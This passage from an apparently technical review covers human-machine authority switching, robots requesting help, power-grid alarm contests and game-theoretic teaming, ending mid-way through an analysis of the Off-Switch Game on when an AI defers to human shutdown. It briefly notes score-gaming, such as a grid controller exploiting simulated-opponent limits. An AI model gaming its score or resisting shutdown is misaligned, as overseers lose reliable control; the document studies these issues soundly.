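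*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes a simulation in which a simple switching rule did worse than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. A drone had to descend to a target height in 30 steps. The simulated human steered it there quickly at a high control cost, and the machine did so slowly at a low one. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 43.2 for the human alone, 45.6 for the machine alone, 55.3 for a rule that called the human whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed threshold, and 40.5 for the optimal switching policy. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the rule's poor result to unnecessary switches, but it made only 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for the optimal policy. The timing of the switches is a more likely cause, because a switch in their model costs more the further the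 drone is from its target, and the threshold rule calls the human when the error is large.

The model also allows for a supervisor who doesn't always step in. If a takeover attempt carries a penalty of $h$ and succeeds with probability $p$, it is worthwhile only when human control would save more than $h/p$. For example, if the penalty is 5 and attempts succeed half the time, human control must save more than 10. However, the policy improved on the human alone by only about 6 percent, and it was given in advance the exact probability that the simulated supervisor would act at each step.

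### Learning whom to trust

A new team doesn't know these probabilities. Balazadeh and colleagues estimate them with UCRL2-MC, a variant of UCRL2, a well-known algorithm for learning in an unfamiliar environment. "MC" stands for "multiple confidence sets". The algorithm counts how often each driver took each action in each state and, separately, how often each action led to each next state. It uses these counts to estimate the probabilities and to compute a confidence set around each estimate, which is the range of probabilities still consistent with the data. Four times as many observations halve the width of these sets.

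Before each episode (one short drive), the algorithm assumes the most favourable probabilities that the sets allow. Suppose a driver has avoided an obstacle in 60 percent of recorded cases, and the set allows the probabilities to differ from the record by 0.4 in total. The algorithm can then move 0.2 from the bad outcome to the good one and plan as if this driver will avoid the obstacle 80 percent of the time. It runs the backward calculation with these probabilities, lets the drivers drive, and updates its counts. This optimism makes the algorithm explore, because a driver with a short record gets a high estimate and therefore a turn. If the driver turns out to be bad, the new data lower the estimate.

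Balazadeh and colleagues measure success by regret, the total extra cost compared with using the best switching policy from the start. They prove that, with high probability, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps therefore produce about ten times as much regret, and the average regret per step falls to about a tenth. Whenever regret is "sublinear", meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, this average eventually approaches zero. The bound does not limit the harm on any single drive, especially an early one. Low regret also does not guarantee good driving, because even the best switching policy can only divide the work between these particular drivers, who may both be poor.

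The separate counts are most useful when there are many teams. Steering left has the same effect on a car whoever is driving, but drivers differ in how often they do it. Ordinary UCRL2 merges the two into one record of where the car ended up after a particular driver took control, which is of little use to another team. With UCRL2-MC, a car manufacturer could pool the road data from all its cars and learn only the habits of each driver separately. The part of the bound on total regret that is due to the environment then grows with the square root of the number of teams, so it is ten times as large for a hundred teams as for one, instead of a hundred times. A single team gets no such benefit, and its bound can be slightly worse than with UCRL2.

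The simulated drives supported this. A car moved down a three-lane road for ten steps, steering left, right or straight on. The penalty was 2 for landing on grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for a cell next to another car. The machine driver had trained only on roads without other cars. The simulated human estimated the penalty for each of the three cells ahead, with some random error, and steered for the one with the lowest estimate. As a result, the human drove better than the machine in traffic but worse on an empty road. UCRL2-MC learned to use the machine on empty roads and to switch to the human as traffic grew. It used the human more often when there was no penalty for human effort or for switching.

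Over 20,000 drives by one team, UCRL2-MC had about the same regret as UCRL2, while the human alone and the machine alone kept accumulating regret at a steady rate. With ten teams of differing human skill and 5,000 drives each, UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than UCRL2.

### Training the machine for its share of the work

Balazadeh and colleagues treat both drivers as fixed, but a machine trained to drive alone isn't necessarily the best partner. Suppose half of all situations are of type X and half of type Y, and the human's average cost is 5 on X and 2 on Y. Machine A costs 3 on both. Machine B costs 1 on X and 9 on Y. Alone, A is better, with an average of 3 against 5. In a team that gives each situation to whoever handles it better, A takes X and the human takes Y, for an average of 2.5. With B, the average is 1.5, because the human handles all the Y situations, where B does badly.

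This is the idea behind algorithmic triage, in which the machine and the rule for dividing the work train together. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, apply it to sequences of decisions. Their triage rule compares two values for each state,

$$Q(s,d)=c_c(d)+\sum_a \pi_d(a\mid s)\,q(s,a),$$

one with $d$ as the machine and one with $d$ as the human. Here $\pi_d$ is that party's policy and $q(s,a)$ is the expected future cost after action $a$, assuming the team goes on dividing the work in the same way. Since these are costs, the party with the lower value gets control. The machine's policy is updated only on states where the rule has put the machine in charge, so it improves at its own share of the work and ignores the rest.

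The best division of work depends on what the machine can do, and what the machine learns depends on the division. Training has two stages. The first is offline and uses recordings of the human driving alone. The algorithm reweights each recorded action by how likely the planned human-machine team would have been to take it, so nobody has to hand control to an untrained machine. However, it can only reweight actions the human took at least occasionally, and a careful driver's recordings may contain few of the emergencies in which a machine would be most useful. The second stage is on-policy, meaning that the human and the machine drive together under the current triage rule and the algorithm learns from the results. This stage can pick up changes in the human's driving that are caused by the switching and are therefore absent from the old recordings.

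Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on a similar three-lane road with 20-step drives, after 60,000 recorded drives and 100,000 or 200,000 joint ones. The simulated human always steered toward the next cell with the lowest penalty, and each scenario gave the drivers different blind spots.

In one scenario, the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass. The team did better than either driver alone, with the machine in control about 45 percent of the time. In another, the machine could see everything, but each step it drove carried a penalty of 1, to represent a human who wants to keep driving. The team again did better than either alone, and the machine drove only about 25 percent of the time, stepping in to avoid danger.

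These two results support sharing the work, but they don't show that the machine has to be trained for its share. Straitouri and colleagues also tested a team with a fixed machine that had trained to drive alone, and in both scenarios this team performed about as well as the jointly trained one. Joint training had an advantage only in a third scenario, where the human briefly failed to notice cars just after taking over. In one drive, the team with the fixed machine gave the human control to avoid a stone the machine couldn't see, and the human then steered into a cell with a car. The jointly trained machine kept control and took a different route a row earlier. Because the fixed machine had missed the joint training stage, the experiment can't separate the benefit of training for a share of the work from the benefit of training longer with the human present.

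### When the person does not stay the same

The basic two-layer model assumes that people drive the same way whether they have just taken the wheel or were already driving. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their theory still works if each driver's policy can also depend on who had control one step earlier. The algorithm then needs more data, because it keeps separate counts for drivers who have just taken over and those who were already driving. This would cover the third scenario above, in which the lapse lasts one step, but not a driver who needs several steps to get a full picture of the road, since the model would treat that driver as fully recovered from the second step.

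People also tire, so *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds the person's workload so far to the state. The system sorts images, and each one sent to the human raises the workload by one. The human's accuracy first improves with practice and then declines. In the largest of four tests, the simulated experts peaked at 80 to 100 percent accuracy and could eventually fall to 40 to 50 percent, while the machine alone was right on 65 percent of images. An expert who is worth consulting early in a session may therefore be less accurate than the machine later, and sending the expert easy images may make them less accurate on harder ones that follow.

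The system learned this by reinforcement learning, with limits on how much work the human could receive, and it was more accurate than earlier deferral methods on all four sets of images. But the tests used the same kind of fatigue curves as the training. The simulated experts were also equally likely to misjudge any image, easy or hard, whereas real experts and machines often find different cases difficult.

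Experiments with people show that a single handover can change how well they judge. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people working with wildlife conservation data were much more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding AI predictions that were likely to mislead clinicians partly offset the harm from inaccurate advice, but clinicians who knew that the system was abstaining made significantly more false negative errors. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A switching policy based on records of the same clinicians working alone would overestimate how reliably they catch problems when the system abstains.

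The number of possible situations is a further difficulty. The road in the UCRL2-MC experiments had about 1,900 states, few enough to keep counts for each. The drivers in the triage experiments could see six rows ahead, 19 cells in all. Each cell could be one of four types, which allows about 275 billion combinations. Straitouri and colleagues therefore used neural networks, which can generalise from one road to a similar one. Their proof that the value estimates converge does not cover these networks, because it requires a fixed triage rule and a much simpler kind of approximation.

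Learning who should act also requires sometimes giving control to the wrong party. UCRL2-MC learns whether the human or the machine drives better in heavy traffic by letting both drive in it, even if the machine has never encountered another car. The triage method starts more safely, by learning from recordings, but early in its second stage it gives control to the apparently worse party on one step in 20, or about once per drive. Neither method limits how dangerous these experiments may be, so on a real road somebody would have to decide which are acceptable. Avoiding them also has a drawback, because a system that rarely calls the expert learns little about the expert. In the study of experts with a backlog, the experts answered about 25,000 queries when the penalty for waiting was low and only about 11,000 when it was high.

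In all of these switching experiments, programs stood in for the human drivers and supervisors. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) later tested real people on a sequential task, fighting a simulated wildfire, but the AI system narrowed the set of actions they could choose from instead of taking control. Participants made every decision, so control never switched during the task.

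### Proposing, approving and carrying out

A switching policy treats a handover as a single event, after which the chosen party acts. In practice, a machine may suggest an action for the person to carry out, or request permission to act itself, and the person may refuse or not notice. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates three stages: proposing an action, evaluating it, and executing the result. The outcome of a proposal depends on the current level of autonomy and on how attentive the person is.

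| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The human | The human |
| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot |
| Advice | The robot proposes, and the human accepts or picks something else | The human |
| Authorization | The robot proposes, and the human accepts or refuses | The robot if the human accepts, otherwise the human |
| Recovery | A fallback policy, when the interaction has failed | A safety mechanism or outside help |

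Any of these could be written into an ordinary Markov decision process by adjusting the transition probabilities, but that would combine the chance that a person accepts a suggestion with the chance that the robot slips while carrying it out. Keeping the two separate lets an engineer change the model of the person without changing the model of the robot.

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between three bridges. The human gives little weight to the future, with a discount factor of 0.2, while the robot's is 0.99. Left alone, the human takes a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot takes one worth about 120. A third bridge offers a large later reward but has a high immediate cost, which is lower for the human than for the robot. If the robot advises this bridge and the human takes it, the result is worth 132. If the human rejects the advice, the team gets the safe bridge. With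 $\rho$ as the probability of acceptance, advice is worth

$$132\rho+16.6\,(1-\rho).$$

This exceeds 120 only if $\rho$ is at least about 0.90. Advice is worth 126 at 0.95 and 40 at 0.2. So even if the robot knows a better plan than acting alone, it should still act alone unless it is nearly certain that the person will follow its advice. The calculation uses the human's short-sighted discount factor for the safe bridge and the robot's for the other outcomes, but using the robot's throughout lowers the threshold only to 0.89.

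Acceptance that high may be hard to get, because the human values the recommended bridge at 14.7, slightly less than the safe one. In a larger simulated version of the task, the human's chance of accepting advice to cross it rose from 0.47 at the lowest level of attention to 0.86 at the highest. At low and medium attention, the best advice was to go elsewhere. No real people took part, and the robot had direct access to the human's attention level, which a working system would have to estimate from behaviour.

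## When the machine asks for help

A machine can also start a handover by requesting one. The operator then decides whether to place a waypoint, take the controls or ignore the request. As with the advice about which bridge to cross, the value of a request depends on how the operator responds. But many alert policies use only information about the machine, sending a request whenever some measurement suggests that it is in trouble.

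### Signs of trouble

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold. As a baseline for their tunnel robot, Jiang and colleagues built one that sends an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or when its map has not grown for 10 seconds. Operators can easily understand such rules. But the alert comes only after the robot has lost that time, and a robot inching safely through a narrow gap can trigger the same alert as one that is stuck there.

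A machine may also ask for help when it is uncertain what to do. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, because a robot at a junction with two equally good passages may be equally likely to choose either and need no help. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection to systems that predict how far the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's. Even a small difference can ruin a grasp, while a large one is harmless when the gripper is crossing open space.

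ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and risk instead. To measure novelty, it trains several copies of the robot's policy on different random samples of the supervisor's demonstrations and compares the actions they propose. If three copies propose moving the gripper by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres, the variance is 0.007 and the situation is probably familiar. If they propose −2, 0.5 and 3 centimetres, the variance is 4.2, and the demonstrations evidently give no clear guidance. Familiar situations can also be difficult, however, so the system estimates risk separately:

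$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_G(s,a).$$

Here $Q_G$ is a Q-value learned with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it is a discounted probability of success. Because of the discounting, "risk" also increases with delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63, while one with an even chance of succeeding in 20 steps has a risk of 0.59.

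The robot hands over control when either measure exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk has fallen below the median for the states it has visited. This stricter condition keeps control from switching back and forth.

The designer sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1 percent, each threshold is set so that 1 percent of the states visited so far exceed it. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent, so the total was nearly twice the budget. This method only requires the estimates to rank states correctly. Its drawback is that the number of requests depends more on the budget than on how much help the robot needs. A robot that has mastered the task will still ask for help in its worst few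 states, almost as often as a robot that cannot do the task at all.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot threaded the ring by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to step in. Removing either the novelty trigger or the risk trigger reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. Some of its advantage over HG-DAgger could come from extra teaching, because supervisors made about 44 actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. But the version without the novelty trigger did worse than HG-DAgger even though it also received more teaching, at 35 actions per successful episode.

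Hoque and colleagues then had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the better of two earlier methods that also request help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and participants found 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, participants did not play the card game and could watch the robots the whole time, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks.

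### States with no way back

Sometimes a robot gets into a state that it cannot leave without help, for example by pushing the object it was handling off the table. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get from it back to its starting states. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such states and uses it to steer the robot away from them and to request a reset.

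To keep the learner away, PAINT gives every action that leads into an irreversible state the value

$$Q = \frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the task and $\epsilon$ is a small extra penalty. If $R_{\min}$ is 0, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value is −10, while staying among recoverable states is worth at least 0. The request is a separate mechanism. It goes out when the classifier's estimate that the current state is recoverable falls below 0.5. So the robot doesn't ask on its way to the edge of the table, but only once the classifier judges that the object has probably fallen.

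The classifier needs examples labelled by a person, and PAINT collects these labels by binary search. The person first judges the midpoint of a recording. If the robot could still recover at that point, it could also have recovered at every earlier one, so the first irreversible state must be later. Each judgement halves the steps left to search, so a recording of 25,000 steps takes about 15 judgements. In two simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. In a third task, where a simulated two-legged runner could flip onto its back, it needed about 750 resets, as many as a version that received the correct label at every step.

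### When the estimate is wrong

A threshold of 0.5 suits a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 30 percent of the states it scores at 0.3 are recoverable. The two kinds of error must also be equally serious, which is rarely true. If an unnecessary reset wastes 2 minutes and a missed request leaves the robot stuck for 20, the robot should ask when the probability of being stuck exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

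In a maze test, PAINT's classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as recoverable, but it marked every other region as irreversible, including places the robot could easily have left. Xie and colleagues point out that this helped training, because it kept the learner on the useful path. But it is a fault in a policy for requesting help, because a robot that strays from the path will call for a reset it doesn't need. When irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may make the opposite error and label them recoverable, which delays the request considerably.

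Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much classifier errors can harm the learned policy. If the classifier is never off by more than $\delta$, the loss in Q-value is at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of more than 200, although no policy can earn more than 100.

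Hoque and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their risk estimate, which they trust only near its training data. In unfamiliar states, the novelty trigger makes the system request help whatever the risk estimate is. But this safeguard depends on the copies of the policy choosing different actions, and copies trained on overlapping data can choose the same wrong one.

### Whether the person can help

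None of these triggers accounts for what the operator could do about the problem. That wasn't necessary in PAINT's tests, where a reset always returned the robot to the start. But a remote operator with a map and a waypoint tool can't always get a robot out of trouble. As with paying an expert's fee, asking for help is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs the harm of interrupting the operator. Suppose one interruption is as bad as leaving 2 m² of ground unexplored.

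| Situation | Progress alone | Progress with help | Gain | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble ahead, but the operator's map shows a way round | 0 m² | 8 m² | 8 m² | Yes |
| Dust has blinded the sensors, so the operator's map is blank too | 0 m² | 0 m² | 0 m² | No |
| The robot is slow but still exploring | 6 m² | 7 m² | 1 m² | No |

A trigger based only on the robot's difficulties would treat the first two situations alike. In the second, a request would interrupt the operator's other work for nothing, and people who receive many useless alerts start to ignore them. The robot would do better to wait for the dust to settle or use a fallback routine. The gain from asking also depends on the operator's skill and how they interpret the alert, so asking is partly a two-player game.

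### A learned alert policy

Jiang and colleagues designed an alert policy to learn when help is worth the interruption. At each step, the policy chooses between continuing alone and requesting help. Its input is a window of recent measurements, such as speed, newly explored area and time since the last alert, together with maps of the nearby terrain. One neural network condenses these inputs into a summary, from which it produces three outputs: the Q-values of the two actions, the robot's predicted progress alone, and its predicted progress if a person intervenes.

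The targets for the two predictions come from recorded missions. For progress alone, Jiang and colleagues excluded the periods when the robot was following a person's waypoint. For helpfulness, they used the growth in explored area after an intervention. The predictions don't trigger alerts themselves, since the robot simply takes the action with the higher Q-value. Their purpose is to make the network's summary keep the information that matters for the decision. Training minimises

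$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{Q} + 0.5\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{alone}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CQL}},$$

where the first term is the error in the Q-values and the next two are the errors in the predictions. The last is conservative Q-learning's penalty on actions that are rare in the 134 recorded episodes.

Ordinary steps earn +1 or −1 for progress, as in the junction example. If the operator answers an alert and progress follows, the reward is

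$$r = 1+\frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in explored area. If $\Delta$ is in square metres, this is just over 6 for a tiny increase, 8.3 for 1 m² and 10.5 for 3 m², and it never exceeds 11. An answered alert without progress earns −1. An unanswered alert earns −1 if the robot gets going by itself and +1 if it stays stuck.

This reward could teach a robot to ask too often, because it counts all the progress after an intervention, including what the robot would have made anyway. Suppose a robot is certain to make progress alone and its operator is attentive. If the alert reward replaces the ordinary one for that step, asking earns a higher immediate reward whenever progress is more than 29 percent likely to follow the help. A stuck robot also earns more from an alert that nobody answers than from staying silent. A reward equal to the extra progress due to the help,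 minus a penalty for interrupting, would avoid both problems. In the trials, however, the learned policy triggered alerts less often than the fixed thresholds did. Conservative Q-learning may have reduced the alerts by lowering their estimated value in situations where the recordings contained few of them.

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the fixed thresholds, a two-score rule and LinUCB. Under the two-score rule, the robot asked for help when its predicted progress on its own was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. LinUCB learns which action earns the highest immediate reward in each situation but ignores the effect on later steps. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 232 m² under the learned policy, 224 under LinUCB, 219 under the two-score rule and 199 under the thresholds. With simulated novices, the figures were 217,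 206, 205 and 190, in the same order.

Jiang and colleagues credit the improvement to combining the predictions with planning over many steps. With planning but without the two extra predictions, the reinforcement-learning policy explored slightly less than LinUCB, at 220 m² with experts and 199 m² with novices. Adding only the prediction of progress raised the area with novices to 216 m², almost the full policy's result. Predicting helpfulness had more effect on progress in the ten seconds after an alert, which it raised from 8.1 to 12.0 m² with novices.

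To check that the person was responsible for the progress, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 simulated robot states at random and replayed each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95 percent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This measures the value of help but not how well the policy timed its requests, because the replay did not compare states where the policy asked for help with states where it did not.

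### Outdoor trials with Spot

In the outdoor trial, each of the 20 participants supervised the Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions while checking the objects it detected. They received no alerts in one session, threshold alerts in another and learned alerts in the third, in random order.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
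| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored significantly more and participants reported a significantly lower workload than in either of the other conditions. Differences in trust were not significant. The share of alerts followed by progress slightly favours the learned policy, because Jiang and colleagues counted any progress up to the next alert. Progress had about a minute to appear when there were 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, but about 35 seconds when there were 17.0.

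Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects, because the alerts reminded them to look at the robot again. An alert can therefore be worth sending even if the operator would have known what to do without it. The policy can infer how busy the operator is only from the history of alerts and interventions.

The trial compared three ways of supervising the same robot, and most of the supervisors were novices. It doesn't show whether the team did better than the robot would have done alone. Even in the no-alert sessions, a supervisor watched the map and could place waypoints at any time. Jiang and colleagues ran the robot without a human beforehand to find out where its software got into trouble, but they don't report how much area it explored in those runs.

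### Warning the operator of a power grid

A late alert wastes some seconds for the tunnel robot, but on a power grid it can come too late for the operator to do anything. When a transmission line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn until part of the grid loses power. Operators can often relieve a line by switching other lines on or off or by rearranging connections inside a substation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that these measures cost far less than paying power stations to change their output, but that the number of possible combinations is enormous. In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, "Learning to Run a Power Network", to encourage researchers to apply reinforcement learning to the problem.

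The 2021 edition also tested whether programs could warn of their own failures. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Each program ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The program could send an alarm naming one of three regions. Alarms drew on an "attention budget" that represented the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most three units, each alarm used one, and a unit took 16 hours to recover.

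An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, so that an operator would have time to study the problem but would not have to stay on alert for hours. For an alarm $m$ minutes ahead, Marot and colleagues give the score as

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. The individual scores they list fit a milder formula, in which the fraction is squared. A week without a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. The average alarm score made up 30 percent of the final result, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

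The winning program scored 57.45 overall and 51.94 for alarms, while the runner-up scored 47.63 and 31.17. Both got through 16 of the 24 weeks. A program that got through the same weeks without ever sending an alarm would have averaged zero for alarms, so the warnings earned points. The winner gave valid warnings for five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up for four of its eight. Judging by the listed scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right region.

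In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the best-timed alarm came too late, only ten minutes ahead. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes ahead. The late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line that brought the grid down in about ten minutes, so a program that waits for an overload couldn't have given half an hour's warning.

The winner sent an alarm only when it could not find a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. Even so, it sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms for eight blackouts. Some of these may have marked real dangers that it then escaped. But the score did not penalize false alarms, so only the alarm budget discouraged the winner from sending too many.

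An alarm rule also has to suit the program it is attached to. Marot and colleagues tried a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 test runs when attached to a program that never acted, but in only 10 when attached to a capable program, because it used its alarm budget on overloads that the program then resolved. Simulating the loss of each vulnerable line in advance raised the figures to 21 and 13. As a machine improves, its remaining failures are harder to predict, and rules that once gave good warnings may stop working.

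For the 2023 edition, the organisers required programs to raise an alert if they expected to be unable to cope with a line failure in the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys. Programs no longer had to guess when an attack would come. Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two teams. The alert score decided the contest, because the runner-up ran the grid slightly better and wasted less renewable energy. Learning when to raise such alerts by trial and error is difficult because feedback is rare. In Grid2Op, the competition's simulator, the reward for alerts is zero except after an attack or at a blackout.

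The 2026 edition gives no credit for warnings. Its score is 80 percent operating performance and 20 percent use of renewable energy, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their controller, which simulates candidate actions instead of using a learned decision rule, completed 189 of 208 scenarios. It also keeps certain lines switched off, because the simulated opponent can't attack a region where one of its target lines is already out, a limit that doesn't apply to real storms. An alarm score could encourage similar tricks. In 2021, a program that had sent an alarm and predicted its own failure would have scored best by failing exactly 35 minutes after the alarm. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this in the failures of the two leading programs.

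The budget and the time window only stand in for an operator, so these competitions can't show whether a real person would prevent the blackout after such a warning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. Unlike the competition programs, GridOptions leaves the operator in full control. An operator who is already working on the problem needs to know how far to trust each suggestion, but doesn't need an alarm to take over.

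## The team as a game between two players

Most methods described so far treat the operator as part of the machine's environment. Designers record or simulate how people behave, and the machine learns the best response to that behaviour. But people also respond to the machine. Once they know when it brakes, prompts them or corrects them, they act differently, and the recordings or simulations no longer match their behaviour.

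Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse keep meeting at a narrow doorway. The team scores 1 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait, and −2 if both go and collide. On the first day, both are cautious and wait. Each then expects the other to wait again, so on the second day both go and collide. On the third day, each expects the other to go, so both wait. Each choice is the best response to what the partner did the day before, but the team never scores 1 because both switch at the same time.

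To escape this cycle, the players need two policies that fit together. If the robot always goes and the nurse always waits, neither can do better by changing alone, so their policies form a Nash equilibrium. The reverse is an equally good equilibrium, so the players can't work out who should go first by calculation alone. They need a convention, and a robot that learned the opposite one with someone else will get in this nurse's way.

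### Markov games

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players. With a human $H$ and a robot $R$, it consists of

$$(S,\,A_H,\,A_R,\,T,\,R_H,\,R_R,\,\gamma).$$

The states $S$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ are the same as before, but each player now has a set of actions and a reward function. Both players choose at the same time, and the next state $s'$ depends on both choices through the probability $T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)$. The value of the game to player $i$ is

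$$V_i(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_{H,t},a_{R,t})\Bigr].$$

Because this value depends on both policies, the robot generally has no single best policy, only a best response to a particular human policy. If the human's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the transition probabilities, and the game becomes an ordinary decision process. The basic two-layer switching model relied on this simplification by treating the human's policy as fixed.

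In a team game, both players have the same reward function. The doorway example is a team game with only one state. The nurse and the robot collide even though they have no conflict of interest.

### A reward that only the human knows

In many shared tasks, the person knows what they want and the machine does not. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a team game in which the reward depends on a parameter $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$, so the robot can earn more by learning about $\theta$ from the human's actions, and the human has a reason to make those actions informative.

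In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches a person and infers which reward would explain their behaviour. This method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, which rules out the person teaching the program. The program might also adopt the inferred reward as its own, so that a robot watching someone make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot's goal is always to increase the human's reward.

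Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. A human who considers only their own turn would make two staples. A robot that expects this behavior can infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn, and the team gains 4.1 on the second.

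Over both turns, making only staples is worth $92(1-\theta)$, making only paperclips is worth $92\theta$, and making one of each is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that when a robot responds optimally to an expert, the human can do better by no longer acting like one. Here the adjustment ends after one round, because the robot's choices are still optimal after the human changes. The change raises the team's expected total only slightly, from 69.0 to 69.3.

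Teaching made a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task. An expert demonstrator drove straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after learning from the teacher than from the expert. It learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly accurate but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same best path.

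Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with hidden information, because the robot's current probabilities for $\theta$ are all it needs to remember about the past. But the calculation assumes that the players can agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming the human in this way "clearly infeasible" and leave the problem of coordination to later work.

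### The off switch

The same reasoning can explain why a machine might let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision about a plan worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the human, propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

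Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting alone is then worth

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 20=7.$$

A perfect judge would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 0=9$. The robot gains 2 by waiting, although it was already 90 percent sure that the plan was good. In general, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

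where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$. With a perfect judge, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the judge errs at rate $e$ on both kinds of plan, deferring is worth

$$0.9\times 10\,(1-e)-0.1\times 20\,e=9-11e.$$

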